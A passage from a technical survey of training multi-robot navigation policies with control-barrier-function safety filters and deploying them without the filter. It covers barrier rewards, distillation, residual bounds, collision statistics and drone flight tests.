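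A correction penalty helped in both arrangements. A penalty on the current correction alone moves the nominal action only to the edge of the admissible set. One that also counts expected future corrections can move the action inside the set, which worked better on tasks where safe actions also performed well. With the better penalty for each task, the arrangement with the filter in the policy did at least as well as the other, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

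In both arrangements, removing the filter leaves only the nominal policy. Safety then depends on whether training discouraged actions that the filter had to correct.

### Adding a barrier reward

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a filter during training with a reward based on the barrier condition, then run the policy alone. Their filter uses the closed-form solution for a single constraint, so training needs no solver. For a single integrator with nominal velocity v and filtered velocity v_safe, the extra reward is proportional to

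min(0, ∇h·v + αh) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term is the amount by which the nominal velocity violates the barrier condition. The rest is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections.

In the wall example from the first section, the robot is 0.5 m from the wall and the filter limits its speed to 0.5 m/s. With σ = 0.5 m/s, as in the paper's navigation test, proposing 2 m/s gives −1.5 from the first term and almost −1 from the rest, for a total of about −2.5. Proposing 0.6 m/s gives −0.14, and proposing 0.5 m/s or less gives zero. The policy therefore scores higher if it slows down itself, even though the filter would have slowed the robot anyway.

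Yang and colleagues tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts of obstacles. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed.

| Used in training | Run with filter | Run without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 1.0 | 7.3 |
| Filter only | 1.2 | 61.3 |
| Barrier reward only | – | 8.1 |
| Neither | – | 48.6 |

Even with the combined method, removing the filter multiplied the failure rate by seven. Training with a filter but without the reward was worse than training with no protection, probably because the filter kept the policy from encountering the collisions it would later cause.

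The reward accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the unfiltered policy. The difference between 73 and 81 failures in 1,000 runs could easily be due to chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. The combined method then failed in 8.3% of runs, compared with 12.4% for the reward alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training. In Kim's crowd, the barrier reward alone also prevented fewer collisions than the filter did.

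The paper's safety theorem covers only the filtered system. It shows that a filter designed for continuous time still works in a simulator with short time steps. Yang and colleagues also ran policies without a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The robot walked around obstacles when commanded to walk into them, and climbed 30 cm steps, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. They give no failure counts.

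### Learning from executed actions and synthetic near-collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues train a team of disc-shaped robots using a central barrier filter. The robots start on a circle and must reach the opposite side, so they all cross in the middle, among two or four obstacles whose positions and sizes change every episode. The method addresses two problems that appear when the filter is removed.

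One problem is action aliasing. Soft actor-critic (SAC) chooses the actions its critic rates highest, and the critic may overrate an unsafe action because the filter always prevented the collision during training. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore use implicit Q-learning to learn from the actions the robots executed rather than the ones they proposed.

This algorithm trains one network, Q, to estimate the return after a recorded action, and another, V, to estimate a somewhat better-than-average return from the same state. Errors in V are weighted 0.7 when V is too low and 0.3 when it is too high. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those for which Q exceeds V. Steps where the filter made a large correction count up to six times as much. The algorithm never evaluates Q on an action that no robot has executed, so it cannot exploit an error in Q's value for an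 unsafe one.

The other problem is that a filtered robot rarely comes close to a collision, so the training data contains few examples of how to avoid one at the last moment. When the policy runs without the filter, a small mistake soon leads it into states it has learned nothing about.

Gadipudi and colleagues fill this gap by *distillation*, training one system to imitate another. At each update, they generate 256 states. In about 40% of them, robots are heading toward an obstacle, a wall or another robot within 0.6 m. The rest are recorded states, half of them with randomly shifted positions. In each state, a simple controller proposes moving toward the goal, the filter corrects the proposal, and the policy learns to output the corrected action. The robots never execute these actions, so this training cannot cause a collision.

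The filter uses information about the whole team during training, but each robot's policy receives information only about objects within 2.5 or 3 m. The policy processes this information with an attention network that accepts any number of neighbours, so the same policy can run on a larger team.

### From training loss to collisions

Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a policy that imitates the filter closely cannot go far outside the safe set. The proof applies to single integrators and to barriers equal to distance minus a required clearance.

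The first step converts the distillation loss L into a bound on the error in the policy's action. Let π be the policy's joint action for all n robots, y the filter's action, and e = ‖π − y‖ the distance between them. Since L is the average squared error per robot, measured in units of the top speed u_max, the root-mean-square of e is at most u_max√(nL).

The second step converts this error into a violation of the barrier condition. The *residual* ν is the rate at which h falls beyond the permitted rate:

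ν = max(0, −αh − ∇h·π)

The filter's action satisfies ∇h·y ≥ −αh, and therefore

−αh − ∇h·π ≤ ∇h·(y − π) ≤ ‖∇h‖e

The length of ∇h is 1 for an obstacle or wall and √2 for a pair of robots, because both robots' positions affect the distance between them. The residual is therefore at most e for an obstacle or wall and √2·e for a pair of robots.

The last step follows h over time. In a step of length Δt, a distance to a fixed point never falls by more than its initial rate of change predicts, because any sideways motion only adds to it. The same holds for the distance between two robots. This gives

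h(next) ≥ h + Δt∇h·π ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − Δtν

If h starts at or above zero and the residual never exceeds ν̄, repeating the inequality gives a geometric series whose sum is at most ν̄/α. At every later step,

h ≥ −ν̄/α

This is the worst-case bound used for walking robots, with the policy's error in place of the disturbance.

With a steady residual of 0.1 m/s and α = 2 per second, h can fall at most 0.05 m below zero. At that depth, the barrier condition requires the robot to retreat at 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 m/s. The policy falls short by 0.1 m/s, so the robot stands still. If h starts at zero and each step lasts 0.05 s, h is at most 0.005 m below zero after one step and 0.033 m after ten. If the barrier includes a margin of more than 0.05 m, the robot never makes contact.

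The single-integrator tests set α to 3 per second and the margin ρ to 7.5 cm for obstacles and 20 cm for other robots, so the residual must stay below αρ. That limit is 0.225 m/s for obstacles and 0.6 m/s for other robots.

### Why the probability bound says little about an episode

Training makes the residual small on average over the states the engineer generated. To conclude anything about deployment, we need to know how well those states represent the ones the robots will reach. The *coverage constant* C is the largest factor by which the deployed team visits any region more often than the training sample does. If the sample leaves out a region that the team visits, no finite C exists and the bound does not apply.

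For the margin to be used up, a weighted sum of past residuals must exceed ρ. The root-mean-square size of that sum is at most √(C·E[ν²])/α, where E[ν²] is the average squared residual in the training sample. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a collision with a given obstacle at any one step is at most

C·E[ν²]/(αρ)²

Over T steps, the bound is T times as large.

One of their policies, for five single-integrator robots and four obstacles, had a root-mean-square residual of about 0.05 m/s. With C = 1, the bound for an obstacle is (0.05/0.225)², or 4.9% per step. After 21 steps, about one second, these bounds add up to more than 100% and rule nothing out, yet an episode can last 1,000 steps. In tests, only 0.7% of episodes had a collision. Keeping the bound to 1% over a full episode would require a residual of less than 1 mm/s.

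The training loss alone gives an even weaker bound. For the same policy, the loss allows a residual of up to 0.49 m/s, and at that value the bound exceeds 100% after one step. The actual residual was a tenth of that because most of the policy's errors did not point toward an obstacle.

Gadipudi and colleagues also measured the ratio of the average squared residual in deployment to that in the training sample. The proof only requires C to bound this ratio. It was at most 0.83 for obstacles and walls, because the sample deliberately includes many near-collisions, but it reached 8 for pairs of robots. When they ran the five-robot policy on a team of 16, the residual in deployment rose from 0.05 to 0.17 m/s, and 16.3% of episodes had a collision.

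The loss is still useful for comparing policies. Across 21 single-integrator policies, its rank correlation with the collision rate was 0.86. For double integrators, the finite time step adds a term to the corresponding bound that can use up nearly all of a 10 cm margin. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore rely on tests for these robots, which include all the larger teams and real drones below.

### Collisions without the filter

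The hardest training scene had three double-integrator robots and four obstacles. The table gives the percentage of unfiltered episodes with a collision and, in brackets, the percentage of robots that reached their goals. The last column gives results for the same policies on a team of 16 robots, without further training. Each entry covers 300 episodes.

| Training method | 3 robots, 4 obstacles | 16 robots, 2 obstacles |
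|---|---|---|
| SAC behind the filter | 98.3 (100) | 100 (99.7) |
| Executed actions only | 8.0 (99.9) | 100 (99.9) |
| SAC and distillation | 0 (95.4) | 13.0 (99.6) |
| Distillation only | 0 (93.2) | 2.0 (92.6) |
| Executed actions and distillation | 0 (93.4) | 7.0 (99.6) |

Learning from executed actions prevented most collisions in the small team but none in the team of 16. Distillation was enough to eliminate collisions in the small team, even with SAC. Distillation alone also had the fewest collisions in the team of 16, so learning from reward helped robots reach their goals but made collisions more common. When Gadipudi and colleagues cut the weight of distillation to a fifth, 97.9% of robots in the small team reached their goals, still without a collision, but collisions in the team of 16 rose to 36%.

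They tested the complete method with local sensing in six settings: one robot with four obstacles, three robots with two, and three robots with four, each with single and double integrators. None of the 300 episodes in any setting had a collision. The filtered robots had no collisions during training either, so these tests show no difference between the collision rates in training and testing.

If 300 episodes in one setting are all collision-free, the collision rate there is at most 1.0%, at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 1%, a team that made 100 crossings a day would have about one collision a day. For the limits in all six settings to hold together at 95% confidence, each has to rise to 1.6%. Pooling the 1,800 episodes gives a limit of 0.17%, but only for the average over the six settings, so the rate in a difficult setting could be well above it. The 300 episodes in each setting also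 come from three separately trained policies. For any one policy, 100 collision-free episodes give a limit of 3%, and three training runs reveal little about how often a fourth would go wrong.

Policies that used a simpler network and received the positions of all objects collided in 7.3% and 8.3% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but their attention network had no collisions in the double-integrator version of this scene even with unlimited sensing range. The type of network therefore probably explains the difference.

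Gadipudi and colleagues also trained policies with the CBF-RL reward, and these collided in up to 44% of episodes with local sensing. This result probably understates what CBF-RL can do, because its designers tested it on single robots, and Gadipudi and colleagues tried only three reward weights, with one training run each. In the hardest scenes, these policies reached at most 13% of their goals even with the filter on, so the training had failed before anyone removed the filter.

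### Larger teams and real drones

The policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starts and goals, fewer than 1% of episodes had a collision in teams of up to 16, and 3.3% did in teams of 20. When all the robots had to cross in the middle, collisions appeared in teams of more than 12. Part of the increase occurs because a larger team has many more pairs of robots that could collide. However, most collisions in the crossing test were with obstacles, where the margin is smaller.

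Gadipudi and colleagues then flew three or five Crazyflie drones at a fixed height without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. The policy had directed them toward each other, and the drones generally followed their commands to within 2.4 cm, so the fault was in the policy rather than the hardware. One failure in 18 flights is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.1% to 27%.

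These flights were easier than independent operation would be because a motion-capture system supplied accurate positions, a laptop computed every drone's actions, and the drones flew a slowed-down version of the simulated motion. The policy received a radius of 30 cm for the real obstacles, although they measured 16 cm. In four flights, a drone entered this enlarged radius, but no propeller came within 3 cm of a real obstacle.

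The proof for single integrators also suggests a compromise between a central filter and none. If each pair's constraint is split in half between the two robots, no robots collide as long as each violates its halves by less than αρ/2. A robot can check its half from its own action and its neighbour's position, both of which it already has. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to monitor these violations in operation to decide where the policy needs more training. A filter on each robot could also use the same check to correct its action. A single integrator in the safe set can always satisfy its halves by standing still, so such a filter would always be feasible there, and it would need neither a central computer nor messages between robots. As at the roundabout, though, fixed shares rule out some pairs of actions that would be safe together. Drones and other robots with inertia would also need a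 barrier that accounts for their stopping distance.
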